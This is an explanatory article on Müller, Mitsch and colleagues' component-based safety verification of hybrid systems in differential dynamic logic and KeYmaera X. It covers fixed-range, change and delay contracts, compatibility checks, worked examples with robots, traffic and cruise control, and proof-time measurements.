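# Component-based verification of hybrid systems with contracts, by Andreas Müller, Stefan Mitsch and colleagues

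## Hybrid systems and the cost of proving them safe as a whole

Component-based verification of hybrid systems is a method for proving a software-controlled machine safe by proving its parts safe one at a time. Andreas Müller developed it between 2015 and 2018 with Werner Retschitzegger and Wieland Schwinger at Johannes Kepler University Linz, André Platzer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Stefan Mitsch, who worked at both universities. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (Mitsch, 2023), Mitsch earned his doctorate in Linz under Retschitzegger and Schwinger, moved to Carnegie Mellon in November 2012, and led an Austrian research project on the subject from 2015. Müller finished his thesis on the method in 2017. The group wanted engineers to prove each part safe once, then prove the whole machine safe using those proofs and some simple checks on the connections between parts.

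### A machine written as a program

A hybrid system combines discrete decisions, usually made by software, with continuous physical motion. Suppose a robot is rolling towards a wall at 3 metres per second, and its software reads the distance every half second and stops the robot if the wall is less than 1 metre away. The robot covers 1.5 metres between readings, so if it reads a distance of 1.2 metres, it drives on and hits the wall. The stopping rule contains no programming error in the usual sense. The fault appears only in a model that includes both the decisions, called the controller, and the differential equations for the motion, called the plant.

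Platzer's differential dynamic logic (dL) is a logic for stating and proving properties of such models. It describes them in a small programming notation, hybrid programs, whose operators Müller, Mitsch and colleagues (2018) list in *Tactical Contract Composition for Hybrid System Component Verification*:

| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x := θ | x takes the value of the term θ, instantly |
| x := ∗ | x takes an arbitrary real value |
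| ?Q | the run goes on if Q is true and aborts if it is false |
| α; β | β runs after α |
| α ∪ β | either α or β runs, and nothing fixes which |
| α∗ | α repeats any number of times, including zero |
| {x′ = θ & Q} | x changes continuously at rate θ, for any length of time during which Q stays true |

These can express common programming constructs. For example, "if Q then α else β" becomes (?Q; α) ∪ (?¬Q; β), where only the branch whose test succeeds can run to the end.

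The 2018 article gives this example of a complete program:

(y := ∗; ?y ≤ z; t := 0; {x′ = y, t′ = 1 & t ≤ 10})∗

In this program, y can stand for a speed, z for a speed limit and x for a position. The program gives y any value, and the test then discards every run in which y exceeds z. The program then resets a clock t to zero. Next, x changes at rate y while t increases at rate 1. This motion may stop at any moment but must stop by the time t reaches 10. The outer star then allows the program to repeat these steps with a new speed.

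This program is deliberately loose. A proof about it has to hold for every permitted speed and timing, so it also holds for any real controller whose choices fall within those bounds.

### What a safety proof has to show

The safety claims in this work have the form φ → [α]ψ, where φ describes the states in which the system may start, α is the hybrid program, and [α]ψ means that ψ is true in every state that α can reach. A run that aborts at a test reaches no state, so it cannot violate the claim. A program with an impossible test therefore satisfies every safety claim, even an absurd one, and a modeller has to watch for such tests.

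The star operator causes most of the difficulty, because nobody can check an unlimited number of rounds one after another. The standard remedy is a loop invariant, a property that holds before the first control cycle and that every cycle preserves. In *KeYmaera X*, a 2015 paper, Fulton, Mitsch and colleagues use a car that can only accelerate or coast:

v ≥ 0 ∧ A > 0 → [((a := A ∪ a := 0); {p′ = v, v′ = a})∗] v ≥ 0

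A car that starts with a non-negative velocity v and a positive acceleration A never rolls backwards. Proving this with the invariant v ≥ 0 takes three steps. First, the invariant must hold at the start, which the initial condition guarantees. Second, each cycle must preserve the invariant, which it does because v grows while the car accelerates and stays the same while it coasts. Third, the invariant must imply the property to be proved, which is trivial here because the two are identical.

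A safety property and the invariant used to prove it often differ. Suppose the claim is that the car never gets behind its starting point, p ≥ 0. This property is not an invariant on its own, because a car at p = 0 with negative velocity satisfies it but violates it a moment later. The proof needs p ≥ 0 ∧ v ≥ 0. Every valid claim of this kind has an invariant, but, as Müller and colleagues note, no uniform method finds it. On larger models, a person often has to find it.

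KeYmaera X, the theorem prover for dL that the 2015 paper introduced, lets users automate such work with tactics, which are programs that build proofs. Clever proof-search programs are long and likely to contain mistakes, so every step of every tactic has to pass through a small trusted core. A faulty tactic can fail or waste time, but it cannot produce a false theorem. The core had about 1,700 lines of code in 2015, and *KeYmaera X Theorem Prover for Hybrid Systems*, the developers' current page at KIT, gives about 2,000. Researchers have also checked the soundness theorem behind the core in two independent proof assistants, Isabelle/HOL and Coq. This design matters a good deal for a method of combining proofs, because it is better not to have to trust a combination rule with many side conditions.

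The safety guarantee still depends on external arithmetic tools and on the model. KeYmaera X sends real-arithmetic problems to these tools, and Fulton and colleagues store the results as separate lemmas so that a user can try the same problem in a different tool. In *The KeYmaera X Theorem Prover*, a conference talk, Mitsch (2018) points out that the guarantee covers a real machine only as far as the machine fits the model.

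### Why proofs about the whole system get expensive

A monolithic proof covers the whole system model at once. This works for one car or one robot, and researchers had used it on train control, aircraft collision avoidance and ground robots. The effort required grows in several ways as the system gets larger.

More parts mean more variables and differential equations, which make the arithmetic questions at the end of a proof harder. Choices also multiply. If ten controllers act one after another and each has two options, a proof that follows every path must cover 1,024 combinations. The order in which the controllers act can matter too. In *A Component-based Approach to Hybrid Systems Safety Verification*, Müller, Mitsch and colleagues (2016) observe that a model that leaves the order open has n! orderings for n controllers, so five controllers already give 120, each slightly different and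 needing its own proof. Earlier case studies in dL had avoided this by fixing one ordering and proving only that one.

Proving a system safe as a whole also makes it harder to maintain. Müller and colleagues consider a cruise control made of a controller, which picks a target speed, and an actuator, which brings the car to that speed. An engineer who swaps in a more sophisticated controller has to prove the entire monolithic model safe again, including the unchanged actuator. This may be the most serious drawback for a product that changes with every release.

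The problem arises in dL even though dL is compositional. Its rules break a claim about a program into claims about smaller programs: [α ∪ β]ψ holds exactly when [α]ψ and [β]ψ both hold, and [α; β]ψ becomes [α][β]ψ. But these rules split a program at its operators, which do not line up with the parts of a machine. If one model contains two robots, they move during the same stretch of time, so their equations share a single pair of braces, and splitting at the operators leaves that block whole. Every piece of the proof may still mention both robots. The group wanted a further layer of compositionality, at the level of components such as a robot, an obstacle or a remote control. Each component would have a contract about what it receives and what it provides, and a proof that does not depend on how the others work inside.

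### Earlier ways of dividing the problem

Others had tried to divide hybrid systems long before. The assessments of their work below come from articles that Müller and his co-authors published in 2016 and 2018. These assessments are based on reading the literature, and neither article reports running a competing tool on its own examples.

The most common model was the hybrid automaton, a finite set of modes with differential equations attached to each mode and instantaneous jumps between them. Analysing several automata together requires building their product, which has a mode for every combination of their modes. Ten automata with three modes each can yield 59,049. Müller and colleagues objected that proving a property of the parts does not prove it for the product, so the whole product must still be analysed. Lynch, Segala and Vaandrager's hybrid I/O automata improved on this by separating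 external from internal behaviour. If one automaton implements another, it can replace the other in a larger system, and the resulting system implements the original. Müller and colleagues had reservations about the verification step, which relied mainly on reachability analysis, a method that computes the set of states a system can reach.

Assume-guarantee reasoning is closest to the group's approach. Researchers in model checking devised it to cope with state explosion. They analyse one component under assumptions about its surroundings, show that it then meets certain guarantees, and check that the assumptions and guarantees of neighbouring components are compatible. Circular reasoning needs care, since component A may rely on B while B relies on A.

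For hybrid systems, the authors found a restriction in each version they examined. Frehse, Han and Krogh replaced a component's motion with a simpler timed system, but their implementation handled only linear hybrid automata. Henzinger, Minea and Prabhu dropped the continuous behaviour of individual components entirely, which works only if that behaviour has no bearing on the property in question, and in a physical machine it nearly always does. Damm and colleagues offered a design framework for controllers with linear dynamics. Benvenuti and colleagues could treat nonlinear systems, but their contracts confined values to constant intervals. (The group's own 2016 method had the same limit, as the 2018 article concedes.)

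Reachability tools handle a narrower class of models because they aim to run without human help. Theorem proving in dL can handle nonlinear motion and symbolic parameters, so one proof can cover every maximum speed, but a person may have to supply invariants and guide the prover. The group bet that this work would be manageable if people did it for small components and never had to repeat it for the assembled system.

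### Traffic networks, 2015

In *Verified Traffic Networks*, Müller, Mitsch and Platzer (2015) first tested the approach on road traffic. They observed that even large road networks repeat a few patterns, and they modelled three: a traffic light, a merge of two roads into one, and a split of one road into two. The models treat traffic as a fluid rather than as individual cars. Each road into a component has a maximum inflow, a capacity (the longest queue it can hold) and a load (the current queue), and each road out has a maximum outflow. A component is safe up to a given time if no road's load exceeds its capacity before then. If a load does exceed capacity, the queue spills back into the preceding component and congestion starts to spread.

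The traffic light shows what such a result looks like. The light alternates between red and green phases of equal length Tc, cars arrive at any rate up to imax, and on green a queue drains at rate omax. For an initially empty road and a time horizon T, the authors proved that the queue fits if the capacity c satisfies

c ≥ max(Tc · imax, T · imax − max(0, omax · (T − Tc)/2))

Suppose up to 10 cars a minute arrive, 15 a minute can leave on green, and the light changes every minute. Over 11 minutes, the worst case is six red minutes, in which 110 cars arrive and 75 leave, so the road needs room for 35. If 20 a minute can leave, room for 10 is enough however long the period, because when the light is green half the time, departures can offset arrivals as long as the outflow on green is at least twice the inflow.

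The merge is harder to keep safe because its model doesn't force the two roads to take turns. Either road could use the exit all the time, so each needs enough capacity to store everything that arrives on it. Without an added fairness condition, no finite capacity keeps the merge safe forever.

Müller, Mitsch and colleagues proved the three components safe in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X. The proofs needed human guidance, but only once. They also proved a theorem that two safe components form a safe combination if the maximum outflow of every connected exit is no greater than the maximum inflow of the entrance it feeds. Software can check this across a large network with very little computation, because it only has to compare two numbers per connection. They built a prototype editor, SAFE-T, in which a traffic operator assembles a network, sees a warning at any connection that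 fails the comparison, and traces how an overflow would spread. They demonstrated it on a model of a motorway exit in Austria.

That check was simple because of the subject. Each component's proof already covers every inflow from zero to the maximum, so neighbouring components need to exchange only one upper bound. This made the method less general. As Müller and colleagues wrote a year later, connections could carry only maximum values, contracts could describe only load, and component behaviour was fixed in advance. The theorem also excluded loops, so where a network contained one, they analysed single paths from a source to a destination. Even a cruise control falls outside these limits, since its actuator sends the actual speed back to the controller that sets the target.

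## 2016: components whose contracts fix a range of values

The method that Müller and colleagues published in 2016 can handle this kind of feedback, and the cruise control is its running example. Its fixed-range contracts keep the value at each port inside a region that never changes, such as 0 to a maximum speed V.

### Five steps

1. State a contract for the whole system, Φ → [CPS]Ψ, where CPS is the complete model. For the cruise control, Φ and Ψ are both 0 ≤ speed ≤ V, so a car that starts in the permitted range has to stay there.
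2. Split the system into components and give each one an interface.
3. Write a contract for each component. Φ must imply the initial conditions of every component, and the components' safety properties and output guarantees must together imply Ψ.
4. Prove each component's contract in KeYmaera X.
5. Connect the components and check that each connection is compatible.

People have to split the system and write the contracts themselves. The paper advises them to use few different components, since each needs its own proof, but enough to assemble the system. This work was still manual in 2020, when *Towards CPS Verification Engineering* (Müller, Mitsch and colleagues) listed techniques for splitting a model as a research goal.

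### Components, interfaces and contracts

A component is a pair (ctrl, plant). The controller contains no differential equations. The plant consists only of differential equations and a condition that limits how long the motion may last. An interface lists the component's input and output ports and attaches one formula to each port, an assumption πin for an input or a guarantee πout for an output. The component can read its inputs but not write to them. An assumption about one input cannot mention another input, so the component can read its inputs in any order. Components share only global variables, which are read-only for all components. In the cruise control, the global variables are V, t (the time) and ε (the longest time between two actions of the actuator's controller).

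With words in place of the paper's subscripts, the two components look like this:

| | Actuator | Cruise controller |
|---|---|---|
| Input and assumption | goal, with 0 ≤ goal ≤ V | reading, with 0 ≤ reading ≤ V |
| Controller | a := (goal − speed)/ε; start := t | target := ∗; ?(0 ≤ target ≤ V ∧ −δV ≤ target − reading ≤ δV) |
| Plant | speed′ = a & t − start ≤ ε | none |
| Output and guarantee | speed, with 0 ≤ speed ≤ V | target, with 0 ≤ target ≤ V |
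| Initial condition | 0 ≤ speed ≤ V | target = 0 |

The constants V, ε and δV are positive, and δV is the largest permitted gap between the target and the current speed. (The paper's printed formula for the cruise controller has only the lower bound, 0 ≤ target. Its prose has the controller choose from the whole interval, and the guarantee needs the upper bound as well. Otherwise, with V at 30 and δV at 1, a car at 29.5 could get a target of 30.5.)

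A component's contract is the formula

t = 0 ∧ φ → [(in; ctrl; {t′ = 1, plant})∗](ψsafe ∧ Πout)

Here φ is the initial condition, ψsafe is the component's own safety property, and Πout joins all its output guarantees with "and". The program "in", written v := ∗; ?πin(v), gives each input v an arbitrary value that satisfies the assumption. In their conference slides, Müller and colleagues explain the formula as starting in a valid state, then reading the inputs, running the controller and running the plant, any number of times.

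Because the input is arbitrary, a component can be proved safe in isolation. The actuator's proof contains no model of the cruise controller and covers every sequence of goals between 0 and V, including one that jumps between the two extremes every cycle. It doesn't cover goals outside that range, because the test discards those runs. The 2018 article by Müller and colleagues requires input assumptions to be satisfiable, which rules out tests that no input can pass.

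Take V = 30 metres per second and ε = 0.5 seconds. If the car is moving at 20 and the goal is 21, the actuator sets an acceleration of (21 − 20)/0.5 = 2 metres per second squared. The motion can end at any time up to half a second, so the speed ends up somewhere between 20 and 21. In general, a car that starts a cycle at speed v₀ has this speed after s seconds:

speed = (1 − s/ε) · v₀ + (s/ε) · goal

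This is a weighted average of two values between 0 and V, so it also lies between 0 and V. The safety property 0 ≤ speed ≤ V can therefore serve as the loop invariant.

The actuator's contract would still allow a very uncomfortable ride. If the car is stationary and the target speed is 30 metres per second, it accelerates at 60 metres per second squared, about six times the acceleration of gravity. The cruise controller is meant to prevent this by picking a target within δV = 1 metre per second of the current speed. If the actuator uses that target straight away, the acceleration is at most δV/ε = 2 metres per second squared.

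### Connecting the components

Parallel composition combines the components into one hybrid program. It puts all the differential equations into a single block, so the plants move at the same time, and runs the controllers one after another before they move. It replaces the arbitrary value at each connected input with a copy of the output that feeds it. In the cruise control, goal := target replaces goal := ∗; ?(0 ≤ goal ≤ V), and reading := speed does the same for the connection back to the controller. Unconnected ports stay open, so the composite has an interface of its own.

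The copy removes the test on the input, so the engineer has to prove that the test would always have succeeded. If X(v) is the output connected to the input v, the compatibility condition is

[v := X(v)](πout(X(v)) → πin(v))

The guarantee on the output must imply the assumption on the input. In the paper's example, a cruise controller that demands speeds from 0 to 70 fits an actuator that accepts 0 to 100. A controller that demands up to 100 does not fit an actuator that accepts only up to 70, because a demand of 85 would satisfy the guarantee but violate the assumption.

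Those numbers work for one connection, but a cruise control has two. If the actuator guarantees only that the speed stays between 0 and 100, its output doesn't fit a controller that assumes readings from 0 to 70. The car would never exceed 70 if it started below 70 and the controller never asked for more, but the actuator's contract doesn't include this, so the check fails. The worked example avoids the problem by using the same V in both components.

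### Why the contracts survive composition

The paper's theorem says that if two components meet their contracts and their connections are compatible, the composite satisfies

t = 0 ∧ φ₁ ∧ φ₂ → [(in₃; ctrl₃; {t′ = 1, plant₃})∗](ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂)

The subscript 3 marks the parts of the composite, and each ψ contains a component's safety property and output guarantees. In the cruise control example, the actuator's half of the conclusion is already the property wanted for the whole system. The cruise controller's guarantee matters because the actuator's proof assumes it.

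The theorem holds because every run of the composite, restricted to the variables of one component, is also a run of that component alone. For example, the cruise controller cannot write to the actuator's own variables, so they keep their values while the controller acts. The actuator's differential equation contains none of the controller's variables, so the speed changes as it does in the actuator's own model. The only difference is that the actuator's input, the goal, is now a copy of the target instead of an arbitrary value. Compatibility ensures that this copy lies between 0 and V, and the actuator's proof covers every value in that range.

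The two components rely on each other, but each uses only guarantees that already hold. The initial conditions establish both guarantees before the first cycle, which is why the cruise controller starts with a target of 0. After that, each component reads a value that the other produced in the previous cycle or earlier in the same one. The contracts also cover values read before the motion starts, because they must hold even for motion that lasts zero seconds.

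Müller and colleagues published the full proof, and a version for any number of components, in a separate technical report. Lunel, Mitsch and colleagues wrote out a related proof case by case in *Parallel Composition and Modular Verification of Computer Controlled Systems* (2019). In their model, each round runs either a controller or the plant, and a timer makes the controller act often enough. Their loop invariant combines both sides' assumptions and guarantees with a formula that relates the last measured value to the true one.

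The controller's proof shows that its guarantee holds after it acts. The plant's guarantee still holds because the controller writes to none of the variables in it; otherwise, the controller's action might make that guarantee false. The plant's assumption holds by compatibility. Without compatibility, the controller could meet its own guarantee and still violate that assumption. The same reasoning works in reverse when the plant moves.

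### The order of the controllers

The composite's n controllers can run in any of the n! orders, and the order can change from cycle to cycle. The theorem covers every order without separate proofs, because each component's contract holds for any permitted input, whether the component reads it before or after another controller updates it.

The order does affect how the car behaves, since each component reads its inputs just before its own controller runs. If the actuator goes first, it uses the target from the previous cycle. Suppose the car is moving at 20 with an old target of 21. The actuator sets an acceleration of 2, and the cruise controller then reads 20 and picks a new target of 19. Half a second later, the car has reached 21. If the actuator goes first again, it has to brake from 21 to 19 in half a second, which requires a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, twice the paper's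 limit. The theorem still holds because the speed stays between 0 and V, but it doesn't guarantee the acceleration limit, which neither contract includes.

Composition in this version is not associative: joining two components first and adding a third later gives a different result from joining all three at once. Three components A, B and C have six orders. If an engineer joins A and B first, the pair acts as a block, and C can run only before or after it. This leaves ABC, BAC, CAB and CBA and loses the two orders in which C runs in the middle. The paper therefore defines composition for all n components together. (The 2018 version is associative.)

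The plants also constrain each other, because their shared motion must stop before any component's condition on it fails. A component that could wait half a second between controller runs has to run its controller every tenth of a second if another component needs that. The extra runs do no harm to the actuator, which recalculates its acceleration each time, but a component that counts its control cycles would count too many. The paper's solution is to write such a controller as ctrl ∪ ?true, which allows it to do nothing when its turn comes early.

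### Replacing the cruise controller

Müller and colleagues expected the largest benefit when an engineer replaces a component. In their example, the new cruise controller has an extra input port for the driver to set the target speed. The engineer has to prove the new controller's contract and repeat the compatibility checks, but the actuator's proof remains valid because it does not refer to the old controller. The driver's port can stay unconnected, and the composite's contract then covers any requested speed that satisfies the port's assumption.

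Müller writes in *Component-based CPS Verification*, a doctoral symposium paper, that without a way to transfer proofs, engineers who split a model into components must verify the composite again in full at every composition step, and a person may have to guide the prover each time. The 2016 paper makes clear which proofs an engineer can keep, but it gives no proof times for the cruise control, so it does not show how much work keeping them saves.

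### What fixed ranges cannot express

The theorem assumes that communication is exact and instantaneous. To include a noisy sensor or a slow radio link, an engineer has to model it as an extra component between the two that communicate, or change the definition of a connection. Later versions handle inexact communication directly. Components also can't have physical contact. Two robots can drive in the same model, but one cannot push the other, because their motions would then depend on each other. The robots can sense each other but cannot negotiate, since the method has no synchronised communication between controllers. Each output can feed only one input, so a speed sensor that serves two controllers needs two output ports.

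The most restrictive limit is that a port's formula can mention only the port's current value and the global variables, not the port's previous value. This is a serious problem for machines that move around each other, but not for the traffic networks, which need only upper bounds.

*Change and Delay Contracts for Hybrid System Component Verification* (Müller, Mitsch and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a robot in a kitchen and obstacles in a back yard. Fixed ranges are enough to prove that the robot never collides with an obstacle, because one contract keeps the robot in the kitchen, another keeps the obstacles in the yard, and the two regions do not overlap.

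If a person can walk into the kitchen, the range for the person's position has to include the kitchen. The robot's proof then has to allow for any position in that range at every reading, so the person could be at the far wall in one cycle and right in front of the robot in the next. The robot therefore cannot safely move through any space that the person might enter. A person walking at 2 metres per second moves at most 1 metre in half a second, which would leave the robot plenty of room to drive, but a contract can state that limit only if it compares the person's position with the previous one.

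## 2017: contracts that limit change over time, and the first measurements

In 2017, Müller and colleagues made that comparison possible by having components store the previous values of their ports. This allows two new kinds of contract. A change contract limits how far a port's value may move from the previous value sent. A delay contract limits the change by the time elapsed, so the person walking at 2 metres per second can have moved at most 20 centimetres after a tenth of a second. (The 2018 article calls these "rate contracts".)

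### A remote-controlled robot

The paper's running example has three components. A remote control sends speed advice to a robot, an obstacle moves around, and the robot follows the advice unless the obstacle is too close. The robot and the obstacle are points on a line. With words in place of most of the paper's symbols, the components look like this:

| | Remote control | Obstacle | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
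| Inputs and assumptions | none | none | received, with −D ≤ received − received⁻ ≤ D; seen, with −S·(t − t⁻) ≤ seen − seen⁻ ≤ S·(t − t⁻) |
| Controller | advice := ∗; ?(−D ≤ advice − advice⁻ ≤ D) | pace := ∗; ?(0 ≤ pace ≤ S) | if seen − position > (received + S)·ε then speed := received, else speed := 0 |
| Plant | none | place′ = pace | position′ = speed & t − t⁻ ≤ ε |
| Output and guarantee | advice, with −D ≤ advice − advice⁻ ≤ D | place, with −S·(t − t⁻) ≤ place − place⁻ ≤ S·(t − t⁻) | none |

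A raised minus sign marks an earlier value, so advice⁻ is the previous advice and t⁻ is the time when the current motion began. The robot's inputs "received" and "seen" are its copies of the advice and the obstacle's position. The constant S is the obstacle's maximum speed, D is the largest permitted difference between two successive pieces of advice, and ε is the longest time between two runs of the robot's controller. The paper leaves all three as symbols, so the numbers below are only illustrations.

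The remote control has a change contract, which lets its advised speed change by at most D at each step. If D is 0.5 metres per second and the last advice was 2, the next must lie between 1.5 and 2.5. Unlike a fixed-range contract, this one needs no top speed, so the advice could climb to 7 in ten steps. The limit only prevents sudden jumps in the advice. The robot's safety doesn't depend on D, because its rule uses whatever speed it has just received.

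In its own model, the obstacle never moves backwards, so it can only move away from a robot behind it. Its delay contract is looser and allows movement in both directions. The robot's proof relies only on this contract, so it also covers an obstacle that moves towards the robot.

Suppose the advised speed is 2 metres per second, S is 1 metre per second and ε is 0.5 seconds. The robot can travel 1 metre and the obstacle can come 0.5 metres closer before the robot's controller runs again. The robot therefore drives only if the measured gap exceeds (2 + 1) · 0.5 = 1.5 metres, and otherwise stops. If the gap is 1.6 metres, it drives at the advised speed, and at least 0.1 metres remain when the controller next runs.

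The general proof works the same way. If the gap at the start of a cycle is g, then after s seconds it is at least g − (received + S)·s. Since s is at most ε and g was greater than (received + S)·ε, the gap stays positive for any forward speed.

The property proved for the whole system is speed > 0 → place ≠ position. It forbids a collision only while the robot moves, so an obstacle may still run into a stopped robot. This is reasonable because the model doesn't require the obstacle to avoid the robot. The formula also does not cover a reversing robot, although the remote control's model allows negative speed advice.

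### What happens in one cycle

The contract of a component with a delay contract has this form:

t = t⁻ ∧ φ → [(store; ctrl; t⁻ := t; {t′ = 1, plant}; in; copy)∗](ψsafe ∧ Πout)

Each cycle has five stages:

1. The component stores the current values of its ports as the previous ones.
2. Its controller makes a decision.
3. The program records the time in t⁻.
4. The plant runs while the clock t advances at rate 1.
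5. New inputs arrive through "in", as in the 2016 contracts, and "copy" transfers values between connected parts inside the component.

A component can read the stored values and both time variables but cannot change them. The shared clock is necessary because splitting a system also splits the block of equations that makes the robot and the obstacle move for the same length of time. The robot's own model no longer includes the obstacle's motion, only a position that jumps between readings. The clock ties the size of each jump to how long the robot has moved.

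This is also why the inputs now come after the plant. The 2016 method read them at the start of the cycle, before the program had fixed how long the motion would last. Müller and colleagues explain that keeping this order would have required severe restrictions on the plant so that the inputs and the motion agreed on the duration. With the new order, t − t⁻ is exactly the duration of the motion that has just ended. If the robot has moved for 0.2 seconds, the new reading can place the obstacle at most 0.2 metres from the old one.

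Before the first cycle there is no previous value, so the initial conditions set each stored value equal to the current one. Otherwise the contract could fail at the start, because its guarantees must hold even when the loop runs zero times.

### Why a limit per cycle is not enough

A change contract could also restrict the obstacle, for instance to 0.5 metres between readings. That matches a speed of 1 metre per second if every cycle lasts 0.5 seconds. But ε is only the maximum length of a cycle. In five cycles of 0.1 seconds, an obstacle limited to 0.5 metres per cycle could move 2.5 metres in half a second, five times as far as it could at 1 metre per second. The delay contract allows 0.1 metres in each of those cycles, or 0.5 metres in total.

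The robot in this example would avoid hitting even the faster obstacle, because it checks the gap in every cycle and can stop instantly. A robot that needs half a second to stop might not, so its controller must account for how far the obstacle can move in that time, however often it measures the gap while braking.

Change contracts are still useful for values that jump when a controller makes a decision, such as speed advice. They also avoid the extra time variables, which make proofs harder. An engineer cannot connect a change port to a delay port.

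### The 2017 theorem and its side condition

The compatibility check changes slightly, because the guarantee and the assumption now mention stored values. For the obstacle's position it is

place⁻ = seen⁻ → [seen := place](guarantee on place → assumption on seen)

The first part is that both components store the same previous position. If the obstacle had stored 10 metres and the robot 3, the robot would register a small step from 10 as a large one. KeYmaera X proved this check and the one for the speed advice automatically.

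The theorem keeps the two conditions of 2016, that the components meet their contracts and the connections are compatible, and adds two more. Each connected input must start with the same value as its output, and each component must satisfy a side condition:

invariant → [store; ctrl; t⁻ := t; {t′ = 1, plant}]Πout

Here "invariant" is the loop invariant from the component's own proof. The condition requires the controller and plant alone to establish the output guarantees, because inputs now arrive at the end of the cycle. A contract covers the outputs only after the component has read its new inputs, but its neighbours copy those outputs as soon as the motion stops.

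The side condition also catches a component whose input test rejects every value. Such a component never completes a cycle, so its contract could be true no matter what its outputs did during the motion.

In the example, the condition takes no extra work. The remote control and the obstacle have no inputs, so the condition follows from their contracts. The robot has no outputs, so it has nothing to guarantee. The composite then satisfies all the contracts together. Since "seen" equals "place" after every copy, the robot's proof about the measured position also holds for the true position.

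The theorem extends to any number of components, but Müller and colleagues say in their technical report that the proof tactic, the software that applied the theorem, handled only two at the time. They merged the remote control and the obstacle into a single component so they could use the tactic on their own example.

### Four case studies

The group tested the method on this robot and on three systems that researchers had earlier proved safe as monolithic models. *A Benchmark for Component-based Hybrid Systems Safety Verification* (Müller, Mitsch and colleagues, 2017) describes the components of these three systems in detail.

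**European Train Control System.** A radio-block controller tells a train by radio how far its permission to travel extends and how fast it may be going when it leaves that stretch. The train's proof has to show that beyond the end point m its speed is at most d. This would be impossible if the controller could demand any speed at any point, so a change contract limits each new command by the train's braking power b:

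(d⁻)² − d² ≤ 2b·(m − m⁻)

Suppose the controller lowers the exit speed from 30 to 20 metres per second, and the train can brake at 1 metre per second squared. Slowing down takes (900 − 400)/2 = 250 metres, so the new end point must lie at least 250 metres beyond the old one. Because the permitted end point depends on the speed, one port carries both values, with a joint formula.

**Robot collision avoidance.** This robot drives along curves on a plane, which requires nonlinear differential equations, and it needs time to brake. The obstacle has a delay contract with maximum speed S. With maximum acceleration A, braking power B and current speed v, the robot may choose a new curve only if its distance from the obstacle exceeds

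v²/(2B) + S·v/B + (A/B + 1)·(A·ε²/2 + ε·(v + S))

The first term is the robot's braking distance, and the second is how far the obstacle can move while the robot brakes. The third allows for one more cycle of acceleration before the robot starts to brake. At v = 2, S = 1, A = 1, B = 2 and ε = 0.5, in metres and seconds, the robot needs about 4.4 metres. The remote-controlled robot, which stops instantly, needs 1.5 metres at the same speed.

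**Adaptive cruise control.** A follower car measures the position and speed of a leader car and must stay behind it. The leader's delay contract limits how quickly its speed can change and requires it to cover at least its average speed times the elapsed time. The follower needs this lower bound, because the danger is a leader that has advanced less than expected. (The benchmark paper prints the inequality the other way round. Both versions are true of a car with constant acceleration, but only the lower bound protects the follower.)

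### Proof times and manual steps

Müller and colleagues ran all the proofs in KeYmaera X on a computer with an Intel i7-6700HQ processor and 16 GB of memory, and used the solver Z3 for the arithmetic. The times below are in seconds. The "Composition" times include the compatibility checks, the side condition and the proof for the composite.

| Case study | Components | Composition | Total | Monolithic | Manual steps: components | Manual steps: monolithic |
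|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled robot | 32 and 101 | 56 | 189 | 1,934 | 0 | 0 |
| European Train Control System | 127 and 608 | 179 | 873 | 15,306 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot collision avoidance | 469 and 117 | 132 | 718 | 902 | 31 | 96 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 135 and 351 | 267 | 753 | 568 | 50 | 131 |

The parts of the train total add up to 914 seconds, not the printed 873, and the 2018 article repeats the same figures. The difference matters little because the monolithic proof took more than four hours, about 17 times as long as either total.

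The 2018 article attributes the gain on the train benchmark to choices multiplying when controllers run in sequence. In the benchmark's version, the radio-block controller has two options, and the train's controller makes two choices with two options each. A monolithic proof that follows every path has to cover eight combinations for each order of the controllers, while the separate proofs cover two for the radio-block controller and four for the train's.

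Where a person had to guide the prover, the method saved little or no computing time. The cruise control took about a third longer with components. Its two component proofs together took 486 seconds, less than the monolithic proof, but the composition step made the total longer. Müller and colleagues explain that the monolithic model is so small that splitting it hardly reduces the number of variables in each proof, while the method adds variables, such as the time at which the motion starts. The monolithic version also used variable-saving tricks that don't work with components.

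Manual steps fell by about two thirds in the robot case and by more than 60% in the cruise control. This may matter more than the computing time, since an expert's hour costs far more than a computer's. But the count covers only the steps in the proof scripts, not the work of splitting the models and writing the contracts, which a monolithic proof doesn't need.

None of these experiments timed the replacement of a component, where the group expected the largest benefit. The table allows a rough estimate if a new component's proof takes as long as the old one's. Verifying a new radio-block controller would then take 127 + 179 = 306 seconds, against 15,306 for a new monolithic proof. Verifying a new follower car would take 351 + 267 = 618 seconds, slightly more than proving the whole cruise control again.

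### How far the measurements reach

The four systems are small, and the tactic treated each as two components. No experiment used more than two components to measure how the effort grows, although that growth is the main argument for the method. Two controllers have only two possible orders, so the experiments barely tested the problem of n! orderings for n controllers.

Müller and colleagues took the models from earlier monolithic studies and split them into components. They already knew that each system was safe and roughly why, which makes it easier to find suitable contracts. They say the main open question is whether people find it easier or harder to start from a component-based design than from a monolithic model.

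One person wrote all the proof scripts in a similar style. This made the two versions more comparable, because the running time of a guided proof depends heavily on its script. But the step counts also reflect that expert's habits, and another user might find a shorter monolithic proof or a longer component proof.

It is also unclear how closely the two sides of the comparison match. The original monolithic models fixed one order for the controllers, while those supplied with the benchmark allow both orders. The papers do not specify which version was timed in each case, and a proof that covers both orders requires more work.

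Müller and colleagues proposed a benchmark so that other groups could compare their methods on the three earlier systems, and supplied component models and a monolithic model for each. Users can make the tasks harder by replacing fixed ranges with change and delay contracts, or by adding sensor errors and communication delays. The group's own baseline covers only exact, instantaneous communication. No later results on the benchmark seem to have appeared, so the comparison still depends on the four systems and the group's own proofs.

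## 2018 and after: composition as an automatic proof, and later approaches

The 2017 tactic could join only two components. In 2018, Müller and colleagues redefined composition so that engineers can join components two at a time until they have the whole system.

### Why one order of controllers is enough

The 2018 composition keeps the 2017 order, in which inputs arrive at the end of the cycle. All the controllers run first, then all the plants evolve together, and finally values pass between components.

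This makes the controllers independent of each other. The article includes a lemma that [α; β]ψ and [β; α]ψ are equivalent if neither program writes to a variable that the other reads or writes, so it is enough to consider one of the n! possible orders of the controllers. For example, the remote control's controller writes only the advice, and the robot's controller uses only its own copies of the inputs, so the robot picks the same speed whichever runs first.

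Composition is now associative, unlike in 2016, and also commutative, so joining A with B gives the same system as joining B with A. Besides its controller and plant, a component now has a third part that lists the transfers between the smaller components inside it, which lets engineers build components from smaller ones.

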